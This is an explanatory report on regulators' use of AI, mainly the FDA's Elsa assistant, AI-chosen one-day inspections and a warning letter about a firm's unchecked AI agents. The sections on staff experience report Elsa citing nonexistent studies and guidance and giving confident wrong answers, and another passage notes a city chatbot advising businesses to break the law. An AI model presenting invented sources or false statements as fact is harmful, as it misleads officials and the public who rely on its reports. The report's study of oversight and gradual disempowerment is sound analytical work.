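# How regulators use AI in their own review, inspection and enforcement work

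## What regulators hand over to AI, and why it matters

A regulator is a public body that checks whether firms and people follow the rules. Drug agencies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and bank supervisors are regulators. Tax authorities and benefit agencies are also regulators when they police compliance. The regulated party is whoever the regulator checks, such as a drug maker, a bank, a taxpayer or a parent who claims childcare benefit.

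Regulators have used software for decades. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), newer tools differ because they have begun to complement the judgement of public servants and, in some cases, to replace it. Karanicolas wrote the study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on how they work. Delegation means letting a machine do part of a task that an official used to do, anything from finding a document to reaching the decision.

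US federal agencies' reported use of AI is growing quickly. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 reported uses for 2025, five times the number for 2023. Many of these are back-office tools unrelated to regulation, and agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies also compile their own lists of uses, and clearer reporting instructions probably explain some of the rise.

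### Three kinds of work

Most of what a regulator does is reviewing applications, inspecting, or enforcing.

Review starts when someone asks for permission. The OECD's *AI in regulatory design and delivery*, a survey of government practice, gives an example from Israel. More than 23,000 non-profit organisations there need a certificate of proper management from the Ministry of Justice each year, and the ministry has to decide whether each one meets its standards. Without the certificate, an organisation's donors cannot claim tax refunds.

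Inspection involves choosing whom to visit and then visiting them. The province of Trento in northern Italy, for example, pays farmers to look after land in particular ways, such as mowing by hand or using less pesticide, and the payment depends on the area the farmer declares. The payments agency cannot visit every meadow, so it has to choose which ones to inspect.

Karanicolas defines enforcement as detecting, investigating and prosecuting breaches of the laws an agency administers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, looks for insider trading, which is trading on information the public does not have. Very few trades are insider trades. Stanford HAI's *AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government* (2020) described AI as a way to "shrink the haystack" of possible violations before human investigators start work.

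Mistakes in review and enforcement harm different people. If a reviewer misses a flaw in an application, the public may get a bad product. A false alarm in enforcement harms one person, who may have to prove they did nothing wrong.

### Four kinds of tool

Rule-based automation is the oldest type. The software applies fixed rules that people wrote and does not learn from data. Even simple tools of this type can do harm, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did when it used an averaging formula to raise debts against welfare recipients. The one great advantage of rule-based automation is that an administrator can trace a wrong result back through the logic, step by step.

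Risk scoring at least partly gives that up. A model is trained on past cases, estimates how likely each new case is to involve a violation, and ranks the cases so that staff can check the highest first. In Trento, analysts used a machine-learning algorithm to test the payments agency's existing risk criteria. The OECD, which helped do the work, reports that the revised criteria identified risky requests much better. But if inspectors used to visit one group more than another, the record will contain more violations by that group, and the model may score it higher, which would lead inspectors back to it.

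*Veterans Affairs* (Harris, 2025), a testimony for the US government's audit office, defines generative AI as AI that produces text, images or other content when a user prompts it. Familiar examples are the large language models behind chat assistants, such as the FDA's Elsa assistant for its own staff. Their characteristic fault is producing fluent but false statements. An agent is a generative model that carries out several steps on its own. It might open a company's filing, look up last year's, compare the figures and draft a letter asking about the difference. The official may see only the letter, and if the agent opened the wrong filing, the letter may not show it.

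### From finding to deciding

Each use can be placed on a scale of how much the agency has handed over, from finding, through summarising, ranking and recommending, to deciding. This is more useful than sorting uses by the kind of tool, because a language model may only fetch a document, while a ten-line rule can cut off a benefit.

Denmark's product safety authority uses a tool called SAFE for finding. It searches the web in 16 European countries for dangerous products, a job that staff used to do by hand, and passes on what it finds. Peru's water regulator has software that turns the values inspectors record in tables into a written inspection report, which specialists then validate. That belongs with summarising: the inspector still saw the waterworks, and the machine writes it up. Most of the generative tools that financial supervisors already have in use sit at this modest end too, in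 basic document processing, according to the BIS's *Starting with the basics* (2025), a stocktake from the Bank for International Settlements. (People in the field call supervisors' own software suptech, short for supervisory technology.)

When AI ranks cases for review, it in effect decides the ones at the bottom, because no official opens them. Officials still make every decision on the cases they do open. But if the model gives a cheating farm a low score, no inspector goes there and no violation enters the record. The agency can't learn that the score was wrong unless it also visits some farms at random.

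When AI recommends, it proposes an outcome or a correction, and an official accepts or rejects it. Stanford HAI's brief mentions tools that help administrative judges spot errors in draft rulings on disability benefits. When AI decides, its output takes effect automatically. Israel's system for charities comes close to this. Since 2024, software has checked applications and flagged suspicious ones, letting supervisors concentrate on those. The average response time has dropped from 45 days to one hour, which leaves little time for a person to read the applications that the software did not flag.

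Where a use falls on this scale can determine how closely anyone monitors it. In 2024 the US government asked agencies for extra detail on AI that would "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes. For 2025 it asked only about AI that served as "the principal basis" for them. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that agencies had downgraded, including a Justice Department tool that sorts threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases, the agency's stated reason was that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. A tool that sorts threats still affects which ones an agent reads about first, even though it may well not be the principal basis for a decision.

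### Why agencies adopt these tools

The most obvious reason regulators use AI is that they have too many trades, filings and farms for their officials to check. The OECD describes them as under pressure "to do more with less". ACUS's *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), the conference's formal advice to agencies, lists lower cost and more consistent, predictable decisions as benefits. Consistency helps regulated parties, whose treatment otherwise depends on which official handles their case. The same document also records the concern that the tools may displace human decision-making and discretion.

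Staff cuts push in the same direction. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care and benefits to former members of the armed forces, reported 40 uses of AI in 2023 and 229 in 2024. Harris told Congress that the department's 2026 budget request describes a reduction of 931 full-time posts as consistent with "a shift toward automation and digital services". The order of events matters because an agency can compare the two ways of working if it automates before cutting staff, but has little choice about using AI once the staff have gone.

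Three US administrations in a row have told agencies to adopt AI, and the current one has urged them to move faster. It has also openly tied AI to cuts in the federal workforce. Brookings suspects this link makes some officials more reluctant to use AI.

The last reason is that regulated parties are adopting AI too. Karanicolas thinks regulators may need better tools simply because the parties they regulate are becoming more sophisticated.

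*Closing the gap*, a paper from the ratings and data company Global, describes a similar problem in finance. It argues that supervisors who adopt AI slowly may be less able to assess the AI models that banks use or to follow fast-moving risks. The difficulty is finding skilled staff. Regulators told the OECD that they struggle to match the expertise of technology companies because people with digital skills are scarce and expensive. Many therefore buy AI tools from outside suppliers. Contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed US federal uses whose origin is known.

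### The person who checks

The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who must check or approve the AI's output before it takes effect. In Peru, for example, specialists validate each report.

Automation bias and deskilling can both weaken human oversight. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It develops because people tend to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) cites flight-simulator studies with error rates of around 55%, even where the information needed to catch the fault was available. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice when a machine does the work. Officials who have moved from writing assessments to approving them still need to know what a good assessment looks like. They learned that by writing assessments, which the next recruits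 may never have done.

An agency also saves little time if a person must properly review every output. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that in most settings, either the reviewer will start approving outputs without properly checking them, or a less safe system with no reviewer will outcompete the reviewed one. They prefer arrangements between full review and none, such as periodic audits and monitoring that calls a person in when something looks wrong.

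### The dispute

Automation bias and deskilling affect individual officials, but a larger worry is about the institutions they work for. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power.

Their argument is that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they cannot run without people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and firms need workers. That need gives ordinary people some leverage, whether or not anyone planned it. Once machines can fill these roles better or more cheaply, institutions need people less and the leverage shrinks. Competition makes it hard to hold back, because organisations that keep slower humans in these jobs fall behind those that don't. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the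 political end point as a bureaucracy governed by AI that is effective but lacks working means of democratic participation.

Regulators could gradually lose the ability to exercise human judgement as they hand work to AI, and society would also expect them to stop this from happening in other institutions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how the loss might happen. Managers see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and route work around it. Each time, the institution gets worse at exercising judgement, which makes bypassing it again look more reasonable. In the end, people still have their formal authority but lack the expertise to use it. The paper sets this around 2049, after the arrival of AI that matches people at nearly everything. Finding out whether the cycle has already started in a particular tax office would require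 evidence from that office.

Sceptics doubt that institutions will hand over so much so easily. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from adopting them, and they expect adoption to take decades, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, in areas such as criminal justice and child protection, and found mostly simple types of statistical model that are decades old. One reason for caution is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly flagging cases that doctors had already begun to treat. Narayanan and Kapoor add that regulation often enforces slow adoption, as with the FDA's supervision of medical devices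 and the European Union's AI Act. On this view, people in medicine or finance will delegate to AI about as fast as regulators let them.

The federal inventories only partly fit that picture. They show a fast rise, fivefold in two years, but nearly 60% of the uses whose stage is known were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

Jedlička raises a different objection, that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the people who notice what is happening and organise against it. This does not reassure him much, because he expects serious social conflict. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that government has already become too complex for its overseers to follow, and that AI that makes it easier to understand could let legislators and the public exercise judgement over material they can't now follow.

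The FDA limits AI in medical devices but also uses AI in its own offices. The argument that regulated sectors will adopt AI slowly overlooks this kind of use, because it assumes that regulators stay independent of the technology they restrain. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control of AI, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. A tax authority doesn't face that pressure. People it wrongly accuses cannot take their taxes elsewhere, so correction has to come from courts, legislators or the press.

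Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt the government's capacity. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they describe the American state as hobbled by decades of accumulated veto points and procedure. That might slow an agency's adoption of AI, or it might equally leave the agency too weak to check the AI it buys. Their earlier essay warns against haste, giving the example of a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. It also warns against delay, which can push basic public functions to less accountable private companies.

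A regulator that avoids AI can still lose its independence, because a bank supervisor who has never worked with a model is poorly placed to question a bank's. But if the supervisor and the bank rely on similar models, both may go wrong on the same cases. These correlated errors make the supervisor's check less useful than it seems. The effect of AI on a regulator's independence therefore depends largely on whether the particular agency's staff could still reach a judgement without the tool, and whether anyone would find out if the tool were wrong.

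## The FDA's Elsa assistant in product review

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first convince the FDA that it is safe and effective. The company, known as the sponsor, submits trial results, laboratory studies and manufacturing records, often many thousands of pages. FDA reviewers, including physicians, chemists and statisticians, read the application, question the sponsor and recommend whether to approve the drug. Makers of higher-risk medical devices go through a similar process.

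FDA officials told a 2026 conference of food and drug lawyers that staff used to spend about half their time gathering guidance documents, regulatory history and submissions (Turow, *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, 2026). The agency introduced Elsa, its AI assistant, largely to cut that time.

### From a pilot to a data platform

Elsa grew out of CDER GPT, a chat tool the FDA's drug centre developed for its staff. In May 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced that a pilot with scientific reviewers had succeeded, and gave every part of the agency until 30 June to start using generative AI. As evidence, the FDA offered a statement from one official in the drug centre, Jinzhong Liu, who said that review tasks that used to take three days now took minutes. The agency did not publish how many reviewers took part, which tasks they tried or how often the tool was wrong.

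Elsa went live on 2 June 2025, four weeks before the deadline. The FDA said staff were already using it to speed up reviews of clinical protocols (trial plans) and to pick out priority targets for inspection. They could also use it to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code. The first four weeks cost $12,000, according to an internal slide that Gizmodo cites in *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. Later in June, Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer, said about 6,000 staff were using Elsa each week.

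In December 2025 the FDA gave all staff access to AI agents, which it suggested using for tasks including premarket reviews, inspections, meetings and "review validation". The agency did not explain "review validation", but if it means checking reviews, AI may now do some of that checking too. Use was voluntary, and the FDA invited staff to build their own agents in a two-month challenge. The law firm Mintz objected in *FDA in Flux* (2025) that the agency had not set out clear uses or any way to validate them. The FDA said the systems had built-in guidelines, including human oversight.

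The largest change came on 6 May 2026, when the agency launched Elsa 4.0 together with HALO, a data platform that merges more than 40 sources, systems and portals for applications and submissions. Staff previously had to upload documents into each chat, but the FDA has begun connecting Elsa to HALO so that they can query the agency's data directly. The new version can also draw charts, draft documents, convert scanned pages into searchable text and run agents that staff have customised.

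Most of these uses involve finding and summarising information. Officials at the 2026 conference said that AI was not making regulatory decisions but would not rule it out in future, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026). The agency had said publicly that it did not use AI for enforcement or external communications, but Turow reports that officials at the conference acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about drug advertising.

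### How a query works

A reviewer assessing a new surgical implant may want to know whether similar devices have caused infections. The evidence may be in earlier submissions, files on related devices, the sponsor's trial and a database of injury reports. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, gives a similar example and notes that reviewers traditionally had to search several systems. With HALO, they can search all of them with one question.

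Elsa uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches for relevant text and the language model then answers from that text instead of relying on what it learned in training. In the usual design, the software cuts documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the reviewer's question in the same way and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest. *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (Chew and Yang, 2026) reports that Elsa has the parts needed for this, including FDA document stores, embedding models and a database to hold their output.

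For evidence in tables, such as the number of injury reports for each device, the FDA uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to databases and other software. Sridhar Mantha, then the acting chief information officer, told the conference that this leaves an audit trail, so staff can trace each piece of information to its source.

The software then combines the question, the passages and the data with standing instructions, and the model writes an answer. When staff work with document libraries, the system forces the model to cite them. The reviewer is supposed to open the cited pages, compare them with the answer and decide what to use. The reviewer's own work then goes to colleagues and managers.

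In June 2025 Walsh told the news service of RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that Elsa "can't hallucinate", or make things up, when it has to cite documents from a library, but that without one it could hallucinate like any other model. The first claim is too strong. Requiring citations makes an invented source much harder to miss, but Elsa can still cite a real document for a statement the document doesn't support. The search can also miss a relevant document. If a poor scan hides an injury report, for example, an answer can accurately reflect every page it cites and still omit an important infection.

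### Testing the answers

The FDA has an internal test called REN Bench, which Turow describes as an automated framework for validating the output of language models against the agency's own datasets. Tests of this kind usually give a model questions with known answers and score its replies. An agency can repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the search.

The FDA has not released REN Bench's questions, pass mark or results. Outsiders therefore can't tell how Elsa scored, or whether the agency reran the test before moving Elsa to a new model in 2026.

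The closest public evidence comes from *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a study of generic drugs with three FDA employees among its authors. Reviewers of generic drugs compare an application with the approved original, partly by reading the original's label. The researchers produced more than 17,000 questions about 700 drug labels. Some questions needed one section of the label, some needed two, and some had no answer in the label, so the right response was to decline.

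The researchers then tested ten language models. Given the whole label, the models correctly answered 53% of the one-section questions and 40% of the two-section questions on average. Given only the relevant passages, they answered around 80% of the one-section questions and between 65% and 82% of the two-section questions correctly, so finding the right passage was a large part of the problem. Their citations were often wrong or incomplete. The strongest models declined about 99% of the unanswerable questions, but they also declined questions they could have answered.

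These results do not give an error rate for Elsa. The ten models tested did not include Google's Gemini, which Elsa now uses, and newer models may well do better. A language model wrote the questions and another graded the answers, with FDA reviewers checking only samples. Because each question came from a particular section of a label, the grading may have penalised good answers drawn from other sections. Still, the average label in the study was under 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far shorter than a drug application. The FDA's own results on longer documents would be useful.

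### What staff found

Two days after the launch, Al-Faruque (2025) published several officials' accounts of Elsa in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*. One reviewer had uploaded test reports, asked Elsa about them and compared them with international technical standards. The reviewer checked the answers and found only two minor mistakes. That's encouraging, but we can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many questions the reviewer asked. The reviewer also chose the documents, so this didn't test whether Elsa could find the right ones, which is harder.

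When two senior officials asked Elsa who ran the agency, it named a former commissioner, as well as a chief counsel who had left in 2021. The model's training data ended in April 2024, which explains the error about the commissioner but not the one about the chief counsel.

CNN published the best-known criticism in July 2025 after speaking to six current and former employees. Three said that Elsa was helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries. Three said that it cited studies that do not exist or misrepresented real ones. Employees also got confident wrong answers to simple questions, such as how many drugs of a certain class the FDA had approved for children. Around the same time, a reviewer said in the NOTUS article *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* that Elsa had cited nonexistent FDA guidance when used for letters to drug companies. The guidance seemed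 real enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for it. The reviewer stopped using Elsa for those letters.

Three people's accounts are enough to show that a fault occurs but not how common it is, because CNN did not interview a random sample of staff, and unhappy employees are probably more willing to talk to reporters. The complaints also concern an early version of Elsa, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and, according to the reviewer who spoke to NOTUS, had no access to the agency's files.

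The government disputed CNN's reporting but accepted that Elsa could hallucinate. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, said that CNN had taken information out of context and relied on "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version, as Engadget reported in *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). Gizmodo asked the FDA what exactly was wrong in CNN's story and got no answer. Makary told CNN that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa. He accepted that it could hallucinate, like other language models. HHS told NOTUS much the same, and said that this was why the FDA had added guardrails, disclaimers and training. Elsa's screen carried a warning that it could make mistakes and that staff should verify its responses.

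An invented study is one of the easier mistakes to catch, since a reviewer who looks for it will find nothing. Omissions are harder to catch because if Elsa reduces a 20-page paper to a paragraph, the reviewer has to read the paper to be sure that nothing important is missing. One employee told CNN that staying vigilant wasted a lot of extra time, according to Futurism.

Walsh answered that several people look at everything before the FDA issues it. This helps if the later readers check the original documents. If they read only the draft, they may spot faulty reasoning but are unlikely to notice a side effect that the draft leaves out.

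Steven Musser, a senior official in the FDA's food programme, said at the 2026 conference that an AI tool might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without considering the quality of the studies. Its answers can also change from one query to the next. The point about study quality is too strong as a general claim about AI, since current models can criticise a study's design when asked. But a hurried reviewer who asks only for a summary may never ask about quality.

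### What the official figures measure

At the same conference, officials said that AI-assisted redaction had reached 98% accuracy. That figure is for freedom of information requests, where the FDA must remove confidential business information from documents before releasing them. It does not measure how well Elsa summarises clinical trials.

Even as a measure of redaction, the figure is hard to interpret because the officials did not say what they were counting. If they were counting words, and one word in 50 was confidential, a tool that redacted nothing would be 98% accurate. A sponsor would want to know how much confidential material got through, and a person requesting documents would want to know how much the tool removed without good reason. Officials also said that AI had made handling these requests about 85% more efficient, but that concerns effort rather than accuracy.

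Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI to accelerate drug approvals. That figure does not distinguish a reviewer who dictates notes once a month from one who relies on Elsa to read trial reports, and it is not evidence that either works faster or better. It also cannot be compared with the earlier figures to show a trend, because the 6,000 were weekly users and the 70% that the FDA reported in December 2025 was a share of all staff.

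The public evidence that Elsa saves time is still mostly anecdotal. It includes Liu's testimony and Makary's remark that one reviewer now did in six minutes what used to take two to three days. Neither account covers the time spent checking the output or the share of a whole review that such tasks make up. People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. Gizmodo mentions a study from around the time of Elsa's launch in which programmers took about 20% longer with AI, even when they were convinced they were working faster.

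Kennedy told Congress in April 2026 that the FDA had just approved two cancer drugs in record times of 45 and 55 days. *RFK Jr.’s Muddled Claims on Drug Approval Speed* (2026), from FactCheck.org, points out that one approval was for a wider use of an existing drug and the other for a new combination, so neither drug was entirely new. Both went through a new expedited review programme, so their speed can't be credited to Elsa.

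The FDA has published no error rate for Elsa, no independent audit and no comparison of review times with and without it. This lack of published evidence doesn't mean the tool works badly. Robert Califf, who led the agency under two earlier presidents, told NOTUS that freeing reviewers from tedious tasks was a good use of AI, and that they could use the time to look for fabricated data, for example. He also wanted continuous evaluation. Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on AI policy, told PharmaVoice in July 2026 that the agency was still not open enough about how it uses AI. The FDA may have better evidence internally, and publishing it would settle much of the disagreement about Elsa.

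### Keeping rival firms' secrets apart

The FDA holds the trade secrets of competing companies, and it may not use one sponsor's application to inform its review of another's. Turow worries that a tool that can query everything the agency holds could weaken this separation without anyone noticing. A reviewer might ask how to solve a manufacturing problem and get an answer that draws on a rival's confidential file, and the rival might never find out.

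The agency's main reply is that Elsa does not train on data that companies submit. This addresses the risk that a model might absorb a secret and repeat it later. But with retrieval, the model can use any document the search can reach, even if it never trained on that document. Hogan Lovells had asked earlier whether Elsa would have to "forget" one sponsor's data before moving on to the next. With retrieval, keeping sponsors' data separate depends on which files the search may open for each query.

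Officials say HALO separates data by centre, access tools control what each centre's staff can reach, and the audit trail shows where information came from. Separating data by centre keeps a vaccine file away from drug reviewers, but it does not by itself keep two drug companies' data apart, because both companies' applications go to the drug centre. The FDA would need controls for each sponsor or application to do that, and it has not publicly described any.

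Reviewers have always handled applications from competing firms, and they can't erase what they remember. A good log of searches might even make misuse easier to detect than before. Turow's more practical concern is accidents, since some of the separation existed only because the old systems were clumsy, and merging them removes that obstacle.

### A new model and a new cloud

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, the model behind Elsa. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. HHS told its staff to stop using Claude, and the FDA moved Elsa to Google's Gemini.

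The reason for moving Elsa from Claude to another model had nothing to do with drug review. Chew and Yang, who advise companies that the FDA regulates, warned that the agency would need to rework and retest the whole system, because Elsa's developers had tuned its search and instructions to Claude. They also warned that applications already under review might end up with analysis from both models, and that the two might disagree. They made these predictions in March, while the move was under way. The FDA has not published a comparison of Elsa before and after the change, so there is no way to tell whether it made Elsa better or worse, and the staff accounts from 2025 are a poor guide to how it performs now.

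Sources disagree about where Elsa runs. Buntz (2025), in *FDA's new 'Elsa' AI set to expedite clinical protocol reviews*, reported that Elsa launched on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government, and Chew and Yang agree. Athni places the original Elsa on Google's cloud. The FDA referred to "GovCloud" in June and December 2025 and to Google Cloud in May 2026. Most likely Elsa started on Amazon's service and moved to Google's between December 2025 and May 2026, around the time it switched to Gemini, and Athni applied the 2026 description to the original version. Chew and Yang had expected that Gemini might require such a move.

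### Who is in charge, and who is left to check

Several people who built up the programme have since left. Makary resigned in May 2026, the month Elsa 4.0 came out, and Walsh and Mantha had left by July. Fakhouri said then that it was unclear who was leading AI across the agency, and suggested that its centres might go back to running their own projects.

In September HHS appointed Jared Seehafer as the FDA's first deputy commissioner for technology and artificial intelligence, responsible for strategy across the agency. Seehafer had joined as a senior adviser in August 2025 and previously ran a company that makes quality management software, according to Al-Faruque's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI* (2026).

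The FDA still has no permanent commissioner, the post above Seehafer's. Kyle Diamantas, who replaced Makary as acting commissioner, is leaving, and the White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, in November. On 30 November Kennedy named Sara Brenner acting commissioner, as Gardner reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (2026). Brenner has worked in the FDA's medical device division and has been the agency's acting head before.

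In November 2026 the FDA began writing "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", including on its website, because an executive order required federal agencies to do so. The new term refers to the same tools and does not mean they have become more capable.

The FDA answers most criticism of Elsa by saying that its experts verify the output, but it has fewer experts than it used to. HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025, two months before the launch, and started rehiring some of them in May. Others took early retirement. In November 2026 the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Mintz had warned a year earlier that managers might press the remaining staff to fill the gaps with AI. No public evidence shows how often that has happened. Filling the vacancies would take time, and new recruits would need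 experience before they could reliably notice what a summary had left out.

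## AI-selected FDA inspections and the FDA's limits on firms' AI

The FDA sends investigators to factories, food plants and research sites. The FDA (2026) reported more than 17,000 inspections in the 2025 fiscal year. Since April 2026 the agency has used AI to help decide which sites need only a short visit.

### One-day inspections

Makary announced the pilot on 6 May 2026, the day the FDA launched Elsa 4.0. Investigators spend one day at a site the agency considers low risk, instead of the several days a full inspection would take. The pilot covers food for people and animals, biologics (such as vaccines), medical products and clinical research, in the United States and abroad.

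In its press release, the FDA (2026) gave three examples of its criteria: product type, the outcomes of earlier inspections and "operational characteristics", which it did not explain. Higher-risk and more complex sites do not qualify. The law firm Sidley expects this to rule out most makers of sterile injectables and implantable devices (*FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months*). The press release did not mention AI, but Makary told a conference that these were sites "that our AI is identifying as low risk", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FDA Launches Pilot for Single Day Drug Facility Screenings* (2026).

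It is unclear how much of the choice the AI makes. It might score every site in the country, or it might only shorten a list from which officials then pick. In *One Day at a Time*, the food and drug lawyers Richardson and Snow (2026) point out that the FDA has not named the tool, listed the data it uses or explained where "low risk" ends. The agency also hasn't made clear whether Elsa is involved. Richardson and Snow object that firms can't improve their standing under a scoring system they can't see. The FDA has some reason to keep the details private, since a badly run site could use them to look safe. But it could publish how often the scores are wrong without helping anyone cheat.

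Investigators keep all their usual powers. They can look at more of the site, stay longer or convert the visit into a full inspection, as Foley & Lardner's *FDA's One-Day Inspectional Assessments Pilot* (2026) explains. They record problems on a Form 483, the same list of observations they give firms after an ordinary inspection. They don't have to tell a firm on arrival that they plan to stay only one day, so the firm may not find out until they leave.

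The FDA has not published a protocol for its one-day inspections. Richardson and Snow expect investigators to compare the site with its registration, check that the firm has fixed earlier problems, walk through the building and read a sample of records. A full inspection of a drug factory must cover at least four of six systems: quality, facilities and equipment, materials, production, packaging and labelling, and laboratory controls. An abbreviated inspection must cover at least two. The agency hasn't said how many a one-day inspection must cover.

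Makary argued for the pilot by saying that shorter visits let the FDA see more sites, which makes the public safer overall. This argument is reasonable, especially for foreign factories, which the FDA has struggled to reach. Staff cuts also removed some of the people who arranged investigators' travel. Investigators would make better use of each trip by making several short visits.

Whether the argument holds depends on what would have happened without the pilot. If a site would otherwise have had no visit that year, a one-day visit is a gain even when the AI's assessment of the site is wrong. If it would have had a full inspection, the same error means the FDA loses days in which it might have found the fault. The agency describes the visits as an addition to standard inspections, but its investigators' time is limited, so some of the days may well come out of longer inspections.

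### What 46 mostly clean visits can show

By late April the FDA had completed about 46 one-day visits, equal to roughly 3% of the inspections it carries out in an average month. Most ended with "No Action Indicated", its most favourable classification. Some ran past one day because investigators found something significant. The agency did not give a number for either group.

These results don't show that the selection works, because most sites might pass a one-day visit however the FDA chose them. If 85% of all sites would pass, for example, the FDA could have picked 46 at random and still expected about 39 to pass. To tell whether the selection works, we would need to know how often the sites it didn't choose pass the same kind of visit.

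A clean result is also ambiguous, because the site may have no serious faults or one day may have been too short to find them. The FDA could distinguish between these explanations by fully inspecting a random sample of the sites that passed and counting the faults the first visit missed.

Even a good result from that test would not show that the AI was responsible. Earlier inspection outcomes are among the criteria, and an official could have made a decent selection from a list of sites with clean records. The AI is only worth having if it selects sites better than an official using that list.

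The sample is also small. If a share p of the selected sites has a serious problem, and visits always find it, the chance of 46 clean visits in a row is (1 − p)^46, which is still 5% when p is about 6%. So even a perfect record would have been compatible with serious problems at one selected site in 16, and the FDA's record was not perfect. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 clean visits in a row.

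The FDA said it was developing measures to evaluate the pilot, including how long visits last, how often investigators extend them and how useful the findings are. None of these measures requires a comparison group. A low rate of extended visits could mean that the AI chose suitable sites, or that investigators looked less hard because they knew the site was labeled low-risk and they had planned to leave that evening.

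The agency also plans to use data from the visits to improve its risk models. Richardson and Snow conclude that "the AI gets smarter with every visit", but this is true only if investigators find the faults at each site. If they miss one, the model may rate the site as safe and recommend another short visit.

The pilot was due to run until 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year. The agency does not seem to have published any results since the first 46 visits. A few dozen full inspections at randomly chosen sites would give it far more information than the measures it has announced, and would add only slightly to the 17,000 inspections it carries out each year.

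### Shrimp imports and letters about advertising

An inspection driven entirely by AI is still theoretical, Musser told the May conference. Turow reports that the FDA uses AI to look for patterns in data before and after inspections, and that a pilot looks for signs of adulteration and fraud in shrimp. Officials considered AI good at spotting import anomalies and products adulterated for profit. They did not yet think an inspector could rely on it in real time during a visit, according to Hogan Lovells.

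Imports are a sensible place to try this. The FDA reviewed nearly 75 million import lines (entries for products in shipments) in the 2025 fiscal year and collected just over 25,000 samples. Even if every sample had come from an import, that would be about one for every 3,000 entries. The agency can also check the AI's warnings independently by testing suspicious shipments in a laboratory, though it would still need to test some shipments that the AI did not flag. Neither law firm's account of the conference includes results from the shrimp pilot.

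Officials acknowledged using AI for two kinds of letters about drug promotion. When the FDA thinks a company's advertising breaks the rules, it can send an untitled letter or, for more serious violations, a warning letter.

Turow does not report exactly what the AI does for these letters. Companies send the FDA their advertisements with Form 2253, and the AI may search the advertisements for suspicious claims, help to draft the letters, or both. If it only searches, an official still has to decide whether an advertisement breaks the rules, which may be why the FDA had said that it did not use AI for enforcement. Drafting is riskier because the AI could invent sources, as when the FDA reviewer found Elsa citing nonexistent guidance.

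Tiffany Branch, who heads the FDA's management office, acknowledged that AI, like human reviewers, brings its own bias to this work. Turow advises companies to check each letter for signs that the AI's analysis shaped the conclusions without human review. This may catch false accusations, because companies know their own advertisements and have good reason to object, but it will not catch misleading advertisements that the AI missed, because the companies behind them have no reason to complain.

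### The Purolea warning letter

A month before that conference, the FDA had reprimanded a company for relying too heavily on AI. Purolea Cosmetics Lab, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. Investigators inspected it from 28 to 30 October 2025, and the FDA issued a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on 2 April.

Most of the letter describes violations unrelated to AI. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in several parts of the building, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outside. The company released drugs without testing them for harmful microbes and did not properly test its ingredients. The shingles and herpes products were also unapproved new drugs.

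AI comes up in the part about the company's quality unit, which is responsible for ensuring that its drugs meet the required standards. The owner told investigators that the company used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had written product specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each batch. The FDA found that nobody had checked that these documents were accurate and met its requirements.

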